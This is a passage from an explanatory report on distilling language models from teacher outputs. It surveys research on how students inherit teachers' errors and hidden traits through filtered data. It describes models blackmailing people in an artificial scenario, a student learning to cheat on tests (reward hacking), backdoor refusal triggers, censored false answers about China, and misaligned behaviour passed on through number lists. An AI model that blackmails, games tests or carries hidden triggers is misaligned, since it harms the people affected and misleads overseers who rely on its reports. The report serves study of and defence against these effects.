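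Developers usually know which model is their teacher, but they may not know whether a second teacher or a judge is independent of it. Rawat and colleagues found signs that QwQ-32B had learned from DeepSeek-R1, though they call this result preliminary. If they are right, using QwQ-32B to check R1's answers would be a less independent test than one would expect from models made by different companies.

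### Testing the student on changed inputs

A recognisable style does no harm if the student still does the task. To check this, developers need test items where the teacher's cues are missing or misleading.

The easiest source is gold-standard data from elsewhere, and FOLIO played this part when Mistral's score on it fell after training on ProofFOL. A drop like that is hard to interpret, however, because the new data also differs in difficulty and subject. Controlled changes to familiar items give a clearer answer. Take the rabbit passage, with "Bo has fur" as the statement:

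- Rewording "All rabbits have fur" as "Every rabbit is furry", and making the same change in the statement, should leave the verdict at True.
- Replacing "rabbit" with an invented word throughout should also leave it at True.
- Changing the statement to "Bo has no fur" should turn it to False.
- Deleting "Bo is a rabbit" should turn it to Unknown.

The last two changes are counterfactual, meaning they alter as little as possible while changing the correct answer. Logic suits this kind of test because a prover can compute the new label, as long as the formulas are right.

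*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes an inference test set that combines original examples with model-written counterfactuals. Every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction in the original training data, but only half are in the new set, so the phrase no longer helps predict the label. The additions also changed the mix of labels, raising the score for always choosing the most common label to 41.7%.

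Counterfactual scores can show how often a student relies on a cue. In the example with "not", suppose the student solves a share s of the statements properly and uses the cue for the rest. It scores s + 0.8(1 − s) on the original statements and s + 0.2(1 − s) on statements with the proportions reversed. The gap is 0.6(1 − s), so a student that scores 92% and 68% uses the cue for about 40% of the statements.

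Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, measured such a loss with a cue they had planted. They distilled image classifiers on photos of five kinds of wading bird. A digit in the corner matched the kind of bird in the training photos but was random in the test photos. Three students that learned only from their teachers' outputs scored between 90% and 92% without digits, but 46%, 32% and 24% with a digit in every photo. Guessing would give 20%. The teachers, which had never learned to use the digits, stayed above 97%. So a student can learn a shortcut from its inputs even when its teacher is accurate.

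Chormai and colleagues also replaced the digit in a photo and measured how much the student's output changed. The student's answers depended mainly on the digit and hardly on the bird. A developer can do the same with text by swapping a suspicious word for a synonym and counting how many answers change. The effects in text are likely to be smaller, because a planted digit is a much clearer cue than most habits of language.

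### Telling inherited errors from ordinary ones

When a student and its teacher make the same mistake, the student may have learned it from the teacher, or the item may be hard for both. Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing how often the same student would have made the mistake without that teacher.

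*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) makes this comparison for particle physics classifiers that pick out jets (sprays of particles) produced by top quarks. One student wrongly accepted 235 of the jets that its teacher had wrongly accepted. The same student trained without a teacher had accepted 211 of them, so the teacher accounts for a net increase of only 24. Among the jets that the teacher had correctly rejected, the student's mistakes fell from 303 without the teacher to 100 with it.

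In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, distillation made the student repeat more of its teacher's mistakes, but it removed more mistakes than it added. When two teachers disagreed about a jet, a student was more likely to get it wrong if its own teacher had. These students also learned from the true labels, so a student trained only on a teacher's answers may inherit more mistakes.

An experiment with text suggests that a student can make its teacher's error almost as often as the teacher does. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list one item early, or to repeat an item, in about 20% of their outputs. The students almost never did this before fine-tuning on the teachers' text, but afterwards they made the same error in roughly 18% to 23% of their outputs. Li and colleagues left the faulty outputs in the data, although a simple count would have removed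 them, so the result applies to errors that a filter can't detect.

Testing with greedy decoding, a common practice, can hide such an error. The model always writes the most probable token, so an error with a probability of 20% may never appear. In related runs, where the teacher graded the student's own outputs, Qwen3 students looked nearly perfect under greedy decoding but made the error at the teacher's rate in sampled outputs. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking sampled outputs as well.

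For translation into logic, the comparison could work like this:

1. Collect test sentences that the teacher mistranslates, and store its wrong formulas.
2. Train copies of the same model on equal amounts of data from this teacher, from another teacher and, if there is enough, from people.
3. Sample several translations of each sentence from every copy.
4. Use a solver to count how often each copy produces a formula equivalent to the teacher's wrong one.

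Suppose this teacher's student repeats the wrong formula for 60 of 100 sentences, while the other two students produce it for 35 and 30. About 25 to 30 of those 60 errors then come from the teacher, and the rest would occur without it. The counts don't show which errors came from the teacher. Repeating each training run shows how much of the difference is due to chance.

Comparing errors doesn't always reveal a pattern. Ashok and May found no clear differences between the mistakes of models trained only on human data and those of models trained only on synthetic data. Training can also cause errors that the teacher doesn't make, as in the medical explanations that Jiang and colleagues examined.

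## Unwanted behaviour that a student picks up from filtered data

Filters check each example separately, so they miss a preference, a political bias or a readiness to cheat that no single example shows.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, demonstrated subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through unrelated data, with lists of numbers. Their experiment has four steps:

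1. They give a copy of a model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt (a standing instruction) that tells it to love owls. This copy is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A program discards every output that isn't in a strict number format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists and ask it about its favourite animal.

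Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports the result from the version of the paper published in *Nature* that April. The student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, named that animal or tree 12% of the time, so the effect does not come from training on just any list of numbers.

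A misaligned teacher, meaning one that behaves in ways its developers don't want, also passed on its harmful behaviour through numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues had removed those with bad associations, such as 666. In a test closer to ordinary silver-standard data, a misaligned teacher wrote reasoning traces for mathematics problems, and the group kept only traces with correct answers and harmless content. The student still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. The group looked for signs of the traits by reading many examples and having language models classify them, but neither method found the traits reliably.

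The effect varies a good deal with the trait and the set-up. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer. It explains transfer through steering vectors, which are directions that researchers can add to a model's internal activity while it runs to bring out a trait. For those four animals, adding the vector didn't bring out the preference either. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes transfer of more complex traits than favourite animals, including better letter counting and a tendency to cheat in a computer environment, but found the effect sensitive to the exact set-up. Repeated distillation does not quickly remove a trait once it has passed to a student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the trait weakened sharply in the first student and then faded only slowly over nine further generations.

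### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. If the teacher and student start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever those outputs are about.

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows why. Suppose the model outputs the number 2a + b, its preference for owls equals b, and both parameters start at 0. Raising b to 1 produces a teacher that outputs 1. The student starts as a copy of the original model and is trained to output 1 as well. Training changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output, so a rises twice as fast as b, and the student reaches 1 when a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. It now has a fifth of the teacher's preference for owls, although its training data contained only a number.

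In general, let d be the change that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix of each parameter's effect on each output. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by Jd. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by s = ηJᵀJd. The overlap between the two changes is

s · d = η‖Jd‖²

which can't be negative.

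The guarantee does not hold for a student with a different starting point. If the student in the toy example writes 2a − b instead, training it to write 1 moves it to a = 0.4 and b = −0.2. It then copies the number exactly, but its preference for owls is lower than before training.

The theorem covers only one small step. It doesn't show how strong a trait becomes after thousands of steps on sampled text, or whether anybody would notice it.

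Experiments with numbers mostly suggest that a shared starting point matters. Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in every combination of teacher and student. The table shows how often each student named the owl after training on numbers from an owl-loving teacher.

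| Teacher | Qwen student (%) | Llama student (%) | Gemma student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

Before training, Qwen and Llama each named the owl about 1% of the time, so numbers from other models had little or no effect on them. The selection of training data should have made an effect more likely, because each student trained on the 10,000 sequences, out of 40,000, that it associated most strongly with the teacher's prompt.

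A trait can pass weakly between model families when the student trains on much more data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), students trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Llama student then named the cat in a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while Qwen students did so in 57% to 80%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models and concludes that a shared starting point isn't necessary. The models in those pairs had compatible tokenizers, which split text into similar tokens. Their training was also on-policy, meaning that the student usually learns from the teacher's scores for text the student wrote. These scores give the student far more information than a file of finished answers, so the result may not apply to ordinary silver-standard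 data.

### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested ordinary sentences instead of numbers, which are unusual training data. The teacher, GPT-4.1 nano with a system prompt telling it to love a particular animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences that it had not chosen, on subjects such as microscopes. A model judge scored from 0 to 1 how well each paraphrase kept the meaning, and they discarded those scoring 0.95 or lower. They also removed paraphrases with words related to the animal. A second judge rejected only about 2% of what was left.

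Students from the same model learned the preference for some of the animals. Compared with students of a neutral teacher, they named the dolphin 19.1 percentage points more often and the eagle 11.1 points more often. The effects for elephants and wolves were between 2 and 3 points, and the difference for owls could have been due to chance.

Gisler and colleagues then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults to dolphins, such as a sentence calling them vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Frequent mention of dolphins can't explain this, because the same insults paraphrased by a neutral teacher had no significant effect.

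Translating a sentence into logic also restates it without changing its meaning. A formula leaves less room for choice than an English sentence, but the teacher still chooses the predicate names, the order of conditions and which of several equivalent forms to use. Even if a solver confirmed that every formula had the right meaning, all of those choices would remain in the data.

### Searching for the responsible examples

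Training data attribution looks for harmful examples by estimating their effect on the student instead of reading them. The simplest of the three methods that Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested is called GradCos. It scores a training example z as

score(z) = cos(g(z), g(target))

where g(z) is the gradient, the direction in which z would change the parameters, and g(target) is the gradient for answers that name the target animal. A score near 1 means that training on z pushes the student towards that animal. A costlier method, EK-FAC, also accounts for how sensitive the model is to change in each direction.

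To test the rankings, Weckbecker and colleagues trained one student on the top-scoring tenth of the data and another on the bottom tenth, for three models and three animals each. They measured

separation = (rate after top tenth − rate after bottom tenth) / (rate after all data − rate before training)

The value is 1 if the ranking separates the data as strongly as full training separates the student from the original model, and 0 if it does not separate the data at all.

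EK-FAC reached between 0.25 and 1.30 in every setting when it ranked single tokens. It was much less reliable at ranking whole examples, which are what a filter normally deletes. It often worked with Qwen2.5-3B, was weak with Llama-3.2-1B, and failed with Olmo-3-7B for every animal except the dog. The signal seems to lie in a few tokens scattered across many examples, so averaging over an example hides it.

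Developers can instead keep the example and exclude the suspicious tokens from the training loss. Comparing teachers with different favourite animals worked best for finding these tokens, better than attribution. When each teacher always writes its most probable token, their outputs are nearly identical, differing at about a tenth of the tokens. However, the comparison requires several extra teachers, attribution requires example answers that show the trait, and neither method helps against a trait that nobody suspects.

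### Removing an unknown trait

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for that case, called STIFLE. It relies on the idea that a teacher's trait affects everything it writes in much the same way, while useful skills vary from task to task.

1. The teacher writes datasets for several unrelated tasks.
2. Developers fine-tune a copy of the same starting model on each dataset and record how its parameters change.
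3. They look for the direction of change that is most consistent across the datasets.
4. They push the model a long way along this direction to see what it does, and then subtract the right amount of it from the student.

In the third step, the method in effect divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose a trait contributes an average change of 1 with a variance of 0.01, and a skill contributes 5 with a variance of 4. The skill causes the larger change, but the ratio is 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely in the trait's direction.

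Egan and colleagues tested this on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, using ten tasks, including number lists, lists of minerals, code and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and applied it to a student trained on the tenth. For owls and butterflies, subtracting some amount of it removed the preference without lowering the student's performance on the task. When they pushed much further along the same direction, the students began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. A developer could discover an unsuspected trait that way.

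The tests favoured STIFLE because one system prompt produced the trait in all ten tasks, which made it consistent. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, might not be consistent enough, and the tests did not include one. STIFLE also returns a direction even when the teacher has no trait, so somebody has to interpret the result.

If the trait is known, a more direct remedy is Liu and colleagues' training method, which penalises the student for moving too far along the direction of that trait. For a Qwen student trained on data from a malicious Qwen teacher, the method reduced misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4% without lowering accuracy on the number task.

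### Traits that survive ordinary distillation

Researchers planted the traits in all these experiments, and the strongest results came from teachers and students that shared a starting model. In June 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published an informal study of three traits that its own Gemini models already had:

- Negative emotion: the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. A model judge rates the intensity from 0 to 10.
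- Date confusion: the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarises documents from that year.
- Blackmail: in an artificial scenario, the model uses compromising information about a person as leverage.

The team had found that these traits often survive when developers remove the examples that display them. To find out why, it fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers to the same 10,000 prompts, taken from the training data of Ai2's Olmo 3. One set contained the original answers, from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the others.

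Date confusion and blackmail appeared in the student of Gemini 3.1 Pro but not in the student trained on the original Olmo answers. The prompts were identical, so the difference must have come from the answers. Teachers with more of a trait generally produced students with more of it, though not in a fixed proportion. The students expressed less date confusion than their teachers but blackmailed more often. Negative emotion, however, fell when the team switched from Gemini's own prompts to Olmo's, and after that it hardly depended on the teacher.

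The team had seven hypotheses for why filtering fails, and the experiments bear on them as follows.

| Hypothesis | Proposed cause of the trait | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalisation | Mild examples slip past the filter | Possible |
| Subliminal learning | Any text from a teacher with the same starting point carries the trait | The team counts the different starting points of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash against it |
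| Persona from pretraining | The student recognises itself as Gemini and acts as it has read that Gemini acts | A simple version doesn't fit, because the three traits behave differently |
| Persona from fine-tuning | The student infers from all the answers what kind of assistant would write them | Mild support |
| Underspecification | The prompts don't cover the test situation, so the student falls back on pretraining | Possible for negative emotion |
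| Bad prompts | Some prompts cause the trait whoever answers them | Doesn't fit date confusion or blackmail |
| Fixed in pretraining | Any fine-tuning data would produce the trait | Doesn't fit date confusion or blackmail |

The argument against subliminal learning is weaker than it looked in June, because later reports describe transfer between models with different starting points. But those effects were mostly small when the student learned from sampled text, so subliminal learning still seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

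### Deleting examples and replacing answers

DeepMind next mixed Gemini's answers with those of Olmo's original teachers in one training set. It used a model to find the 734 prompts, out of 10,000, for which either answer mentioned a date, and treated them separately from the rest.

| Prompts with a date in an answer | All other prompts | Date confusion in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
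| Deleted | Olmo's answers | No |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes |

When the student was trained on Gemini's answers to the other prompts, deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect on the trait, while keeping those prompts with Olmo's answers removed it. The same happened for blackmail with the 540 prompts that had an answer involving role-play.

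One plausible reason is that, after deletion, the student has no examples of questions about dates. It has to work out an answer from everything else it has learned from Gemini, which seems to lead it to the same behaviour. An answer from another teacher shows the student what to do instead. The team doesn't know whether the remaining answers contain faint versions of the trait or suggest a whole personality that includes it.

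The prompts that pass on a trait are hard to find because they need not resemble it. DeepMind tried role-play prompts only after guessing that they might matter. Blackmail was also sensitive to many small changes. It increased in a student trained on answers from Gemini for just 89 of the prompts and from Olmo's teachers for the rest. All 89 came from a safety dataset, and either Gemini or Olmo's teachers had refused each one. None of the other subsets affected date confusion by more than their size would predict.

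Rosser and Lee, in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, report similar failures when deleting training examples. They fine-tuned a partly trained Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, such as bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples using a model judge, classifiers applied to the model's internal activity, and gradient methods including EK-FAC, then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again. For most behaviours, this worked no better than deleting examples at random, with refusal of harmful requests the clear exception.

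The student kept validating feelings after Rosser and Lee removed 10% of the data, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Students trained only on programming problems still leaned liberal and still presented both sides of an argument. Rosser and Lee suspect that Olmo had already learned to play an assistant with these habits before fine-tuning, and that training on almost any set of answers brings out that character. If so, no filter on the fine-tuning data could remove the habits. Rewriting the answers may not help either, since the student used bold just as often after Rosser and Lee stripped it from every training answer.

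Deletion does work when the behaviour comes from a separate and recognisable source. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and a student trained on the mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. A model judge then picked 6,000 examples to delete, 5,837 of them risky advice, and the retrained student gave no misaligned answers. Deleting a random half reduced the rate only to 13.9%.

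### A replication with open models

A researcher has since repeated parts of DeepMind's study with openly available models and a training set of 20,000 Olmo prompts. The teacher and student came from different model families in each case, which makes ordinary subliminal learning a less likely explanation.

The blackmail experiment used Google's Gemma 4 31B as the teacher and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super as the student. Gemma blackmails in nearly every run of the scenario when its goals conflict with the company's. The political censorship experiment used Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher and a pretrained Llama with 3 billion parameters as the student, and measured how often the model denied documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs.

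| Trait | Training data | Rate in the student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | None (Nemotron as released) | 4.7 |
| | All of Gemma's answers | 25.8 |
| | Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2 |
| | Role-play prompts answered by Qwen instead | 8.7 |
| False answers about China | None (pretrained Llama) | about 1 |
| | Qwen's answers, without those on China | about 35 |
| | Qwen's answers, plus 660 on China from Qwen | 48 |
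| | Qwen's answers, plus 660 on China from Gemma | about 5 |

The role-play prompts made up only 4.2% of the data, and deleting them had no effect on the rate. Having Qwen answer them removed most of the increase, but the rate stayed well above Qwen's own 2%.

The censorship result is more surprising because there was almost nothing to delete. A classifier found only 4 examples on sensitive Chinese subjects among the 20,000, but the student still denied about 35% of the documented facts, not far below the teacher's 44%. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers, about 3% of the enlarged set, nearly eliminated the false answers. Early follow-up work suggests that the bias may come from answers on politics in general, rather than from the whole dataset.

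A pretrained Qwen model also picked up negative emotion from Gemma 3 27B's filtered answers. After a judge removed 1,011 prompts and answers with any trace of distress, the student still scored 0.68 on the ten-point scale. A stricter filter removed 1,988 and lowered the score to 0.63, a difference within the variation between training runs. Both students scored higher than one trained on Llama's answers, though their distress was much milder than Gemma's. Removing every answer that mentioned Google or its models made no difference, which counts against the idea that the student recognised its teacher as Gemma and copied what it had read about Gemma's moods.

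Blackmail did not transfer in every combination of teacher and student. Gemma's answers produced it in at most 1% of runs with a pretrained Qwen student and at most about 3% with the small Llama. The small Llama was too weak to handle the scenario, so its result tells us little about transfer, but the Qwen student did engage with the scenario, and the reason for its low rate is unclear. None of the candidate teachers showed date confusion, so the replication doesn't cover that trait. Model judges scored all the results, and only one or two combinations of teacher and student worked for each trait. The evidence for replacing answers is good for blackmail and censorship in these models, but still thin as a general rule.

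### When a trait doesn't transfer

In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) found no transfer of censorship in a larger student. They work for CTGT, a company that offers AI models for finance. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in financial reasoning, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher, and then tested both models on pairs of matching questions. One pair covers the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four judges from different companies scored each answer from 0 to 100 for censorship, and the gap between the scores for the two answers in a pair shows whether a model avoids Chinese subjects in particular.

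On 76 political pairs, DeepSeek's average gap was 45.5 points. The student's was −1.4 and the untrained GPT-OSS model's was 0.4, so neither showed selective censorship. On all 152 pairs, which also cover sensitive economic events, the student's gap was 2.6 and the untrained model's was 3.9.

CTGT has a commercial interest in this finding, since the same page promotes its own distilled models and compares their cost with competitors'. But it has published its questions, evaluation code and models, so others can check the result. The finding need not contradict the replication. CTGT's training data covered a single narrow subject, whereas the 20,000 Olmo prompts were general. Its student was also about 40 times larger than the Llama model and already had firm habits for answering political questions. Previous training doesn't fully protect a student, though, since Nemotron had it too and still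 learned to blackmail.

Whether a student inherits a trait also depends on the kind of trait and the form of training. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared two hidden properties of a teacher: knowledge of a benchmark it had trained on, and a backdoor that made it refuse any request containing a trigger. The students never saw the benchmark or an example of the backdoor. Some learned from text that the teacher had written, as in the usual silver-standard method, while others learned to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token. The table shows how often students refused requests containing the most effective trigger, which combined three common words. The teachers refused at least 99% of these requests.

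| Student | Before training (%) | Numbers: text | Numbers: probabilities | Instructions: text | Instructions: probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |

The student barely picked up the backdoor from the teacher's text. Without the trigger, the teacher writes normal answers, so the text contains little evidence of the backdoor for the student to learn from. Full probabilities also show how likely the teacher was to write other words, and the ordinary instructions contained some of the trigger's words.

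Benchmark knowledge affects more of what a teacher writes, and it did pass to students through text. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, students gained an average of 4.8 points from the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions and 3.2 points from its number lists. Part of the gain from number lists was unrelated to the benchmark. The smallest Qwen student gained 2.0 points from the number lists of a teacher that had never trained on GPQA and 3.5 points from those of the teacher that had, a difference of about three questions. The evidence is stronger on ARC-Challenge, where the same comparison gave a difference of 8.9 points.

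Training on finished text therefore seems to offer some protection against backdoors, but *Beyond Owls* reports that one did transfer in its experiments.

### Honest answers that teach cheating

A student can also learn bad behaviour from reasoning that considers it and then rejects it. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes a 2025 experiment with simple programming problems. Each prompt included several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by cheating, with a special exception for the wrong case.

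When told to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, GPT-4o-mini cheated in 28% of its answers. The researchers then sampled ten answers per problem and kept only the honest ones, which they checked with a model judge and partly by hand, leaving 146 examples. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the original prompts, and another with the instruction to cheat removed from the prompts. On new problems of the same kind, the first copy cheated less than before training, but the second cheated more, even though its training data contained only honest answers.

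The likely cause is the reasoning before each program. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered a workaround for the incorrect tests before deciding to write the correct function. Such reasoning looks like a response to the instruction when the prompt includes it, but without the instruction, the student learns to reason this way unprompted.

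The effect depends on the student. When the researchers trained other models on the same data without the instruction, GPT-4o cheated more than before training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated from the start, cheated less. But every model cheated more than it did after training with the instruction. Because the effect also appeared in other models, the researchers conclude that it isn't purely subliminal. They tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they didn't train a student on the programs without the reasoning, a test that would show whether the reasoning traces cause the effect.

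Silver-standard pipelines often remove the teacher's instructions before training. In the translation task, a developer might give the teacher the stored verdict and require formulas that lead to it. The teacher's trace could then consider altering a formula to match the verdict, reject the idea and end with a correct translation. The prover would accept the example, and the student would learn from the whole trace. Leaving the verdict out of the teacher's prompt removes the pressure to match it, and searching the traces for terms such as "label" and "expected answer" can find cases where the teacher guessed at the verdict anyway.

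## Training the student so that it does not overfit the generator

A student overfits its generator when it keeps getting better at imitating the generator but stops getting better at the task. Tiapkin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* by distilling a teacher from an "oracle" model and then a student from that teacher. The oracle represented the correct behaviour, so they could measure whether the student was approaching it or only copying the teacher's imperfections. Students trained on a fixed dataset overfitted the teacher, and generating new data during training largely prevented this. The group identified data diversity as the main protection.

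### Adding human-written data

A team with some human-written examples can mix them into the silver data, as Thatikonda and colleagues did with FOLIO, or train on them after the silver data. Mixing shows the student alternatives to the teacher's habits throughout training. Training on the human-written examples last can overwrite some of those habits, because no silver examples follow to restore them.

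In their study of Tulu 3, Liu and colleagues compared training on mixed data with training on the human data last. They used three tasks, each with about 1,000 human-written examples and 100,000 synthetic ones. Each pair of scores below gives the mixed-data result first.

| Student | Translation | Summarisation | School science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 78.1 / 78.7 | 40.5 / 42.8 | 70.2 / 70.3 |
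| 3 billion | 82.4 / 82.7 | 42.2 / 44.0 | 80.2 / 80.5 |
| 8 billion | 83.2 / 83.6 | 43.4 / 44.3 | 85.4 / 85.7 |

Training on human data last gave the better score in all nine comparisons, but outside summarisation its lead was never much more than half a point. The summarisation score counts overlap with human-written summaries, so a student can raise it by picking up the annotators' style. The training method also differed, as well as the order of the data. With human data last, the student learned the synthetic answers by ordinary fine-tuning and matched the teacher's probabilities only in the second stage, whereas with mixed data it matched them throughout. Liu and colleagues warn that the teacher's biases may remain.

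Human-written text gives a student only limited protection from inheriting misalignment if the student is trained to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities on that text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained students this way on mathematics solutions. The students' rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% before training to 28.0% when the teacher had written the solutions, and to 21.8% when the solutions were the dataset's own reference answers.

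Nobody has found a general rule for how much human data is enough. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data by price. Each example in such data pairs a better answer with a worse one. They estimated that a human example costs about $1.30 and a synthetic example one to two cents. Synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then levelled off. Human data caught up only at $13,000, or 10,000 examples, and only on helpfulness and for two of the three students.

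Splitting the $13,000 between human and synthetic data did not combine the strengths of the two. On summarisation, a Llama student won 52–56% of comparisons after training on mixtures, 59% after human data alone and 72% after synthetic data alone. Banerjee and colleagues used only two random seeds, and a language model judged the answers. They also trained on both sources together, so the results don't rule out a benefit from training on human data last.

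Training on a small amount of human data alone can even make the student worse. In the same study, a Qwen student's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 21% after it was trained on 307 human examples, and it took about 6,000 examples to recover.

Mixing can also fail because the silver data is more plentiful or more consistent than the human data. In *MolmoWeb* (2026), a web-browsing agent trained only on human demonstrations learned to scroll both the whole page and single elements within it. When the training data also included synthetic demonstrations, which always scrolled the page by a full screen, the agent almost always scrolled the page, even when it was trying to scroll an element.

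The best proportion of synthetic data also varies in pretraining. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that about 30% worked best for one kind of rephrased text, but results differed for other kinds. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best share rose from about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 25% for one with 6 billion. These results are weak evidence about the best proportion for fine-tuning on a narrow task.

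Human data matters more when a team trains each new model on the output of the last. This can cause model collapse, a progressive loss of quality and variety. Suppose each model produces a rare construction only 80% as often as it appears in the training data. If every model after the first learns only from its predecessor, the tenth produces the construction at 11% of its original frequency. If half of the data is human-written in every round, the frequency levels off at about two-thirds of the original.

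In their 2026 review, Xie and Hu recommend keeping a core of human data in every round. They suggest a synthetic share of 60–90% for low-risk creative work, 30–50% for instruction following and at most 10% for safety-critical reasoning, but they did not test these figures experimentally. The risk of model collapse is smaller in a single round with a separate, stronger teacher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) associates collapse mainly with models that train on their own unfiltered, repetitive output.

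### Using several teachers

Using several teachers dilutes a habit that only one of them has. If one of four teachers ends 20% of its lists an item early, and each teacher writes a quarter of the data, the error appears in 5% of the lists. The student may still learn it at a low rate. In one experiment in Li and colleagues' *ErrOPD*, the teacher made such an error only 2% of the time, and the student made it about two-thirds as often.

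Using several teachers doesn't reduce the errors they all share. If all four misread "unless", every example that uses the word is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that teachers from different companies can still share errors.

Even with several teachers, the student sees only one teacher's habits for each construction if one teacher translates all the conditionals and another all the negations. Assigning teachers at random within each kind of prompt avoids this. The teachers also need common conventions for naming predicates, or the student may use different names for the same predicate within a problem.

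Each added teacher needs its own pilot and check for unwanted traits. The evidence that adding teachers reduces inherited errors is mostly indirect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists diverse teachers among the protections against collapse, and Tiapkin and colleagues' result concerns diverse data in general.

### Rewriting the student's own drafts

Another approach is to let the student write first and use the teacher as an editor. *Beyond the Answer*, published in October 2026, describes a method called REDIST for questions that require combining facts from several passages:

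1. The student answers each question four times. A frozen copy of the student selects one draft, preferring those with the right answer.
2. A rewrite model corrects the reasoning against the passages. If the draft's answer is wrong, the rewrite model also receives the right one.
3. The frozen copy reads each version and answers the question again. Versions that lead it to a wrong answer drop out, and training uses the one that makes the right answer most probable.

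Qwen3-8B was trained on questions from the MuSiQue dataset and tested on MuSiQue and two other datasets. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Training data | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| Selected student drafts, unedited | 55.2 | 57.7 | 55.0 |
| New traces, written without the draft | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
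| REDIST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

When the rewrite model wrote traces without the student's draft, the student scored only 3 points lower on MuSiQue but 20 points lower on 2Wiki. The new traces may have taught it patterns that help on MuSiQue and little else. That would be a form of overfitting, but the experiments measured only accuracy, so they can't show whether REDIST's students inherit fewer of the rewrite model's patterns. A team could check by counting the sequences of word classes that Wadhwa and colleagues used to trace students to their teachers.

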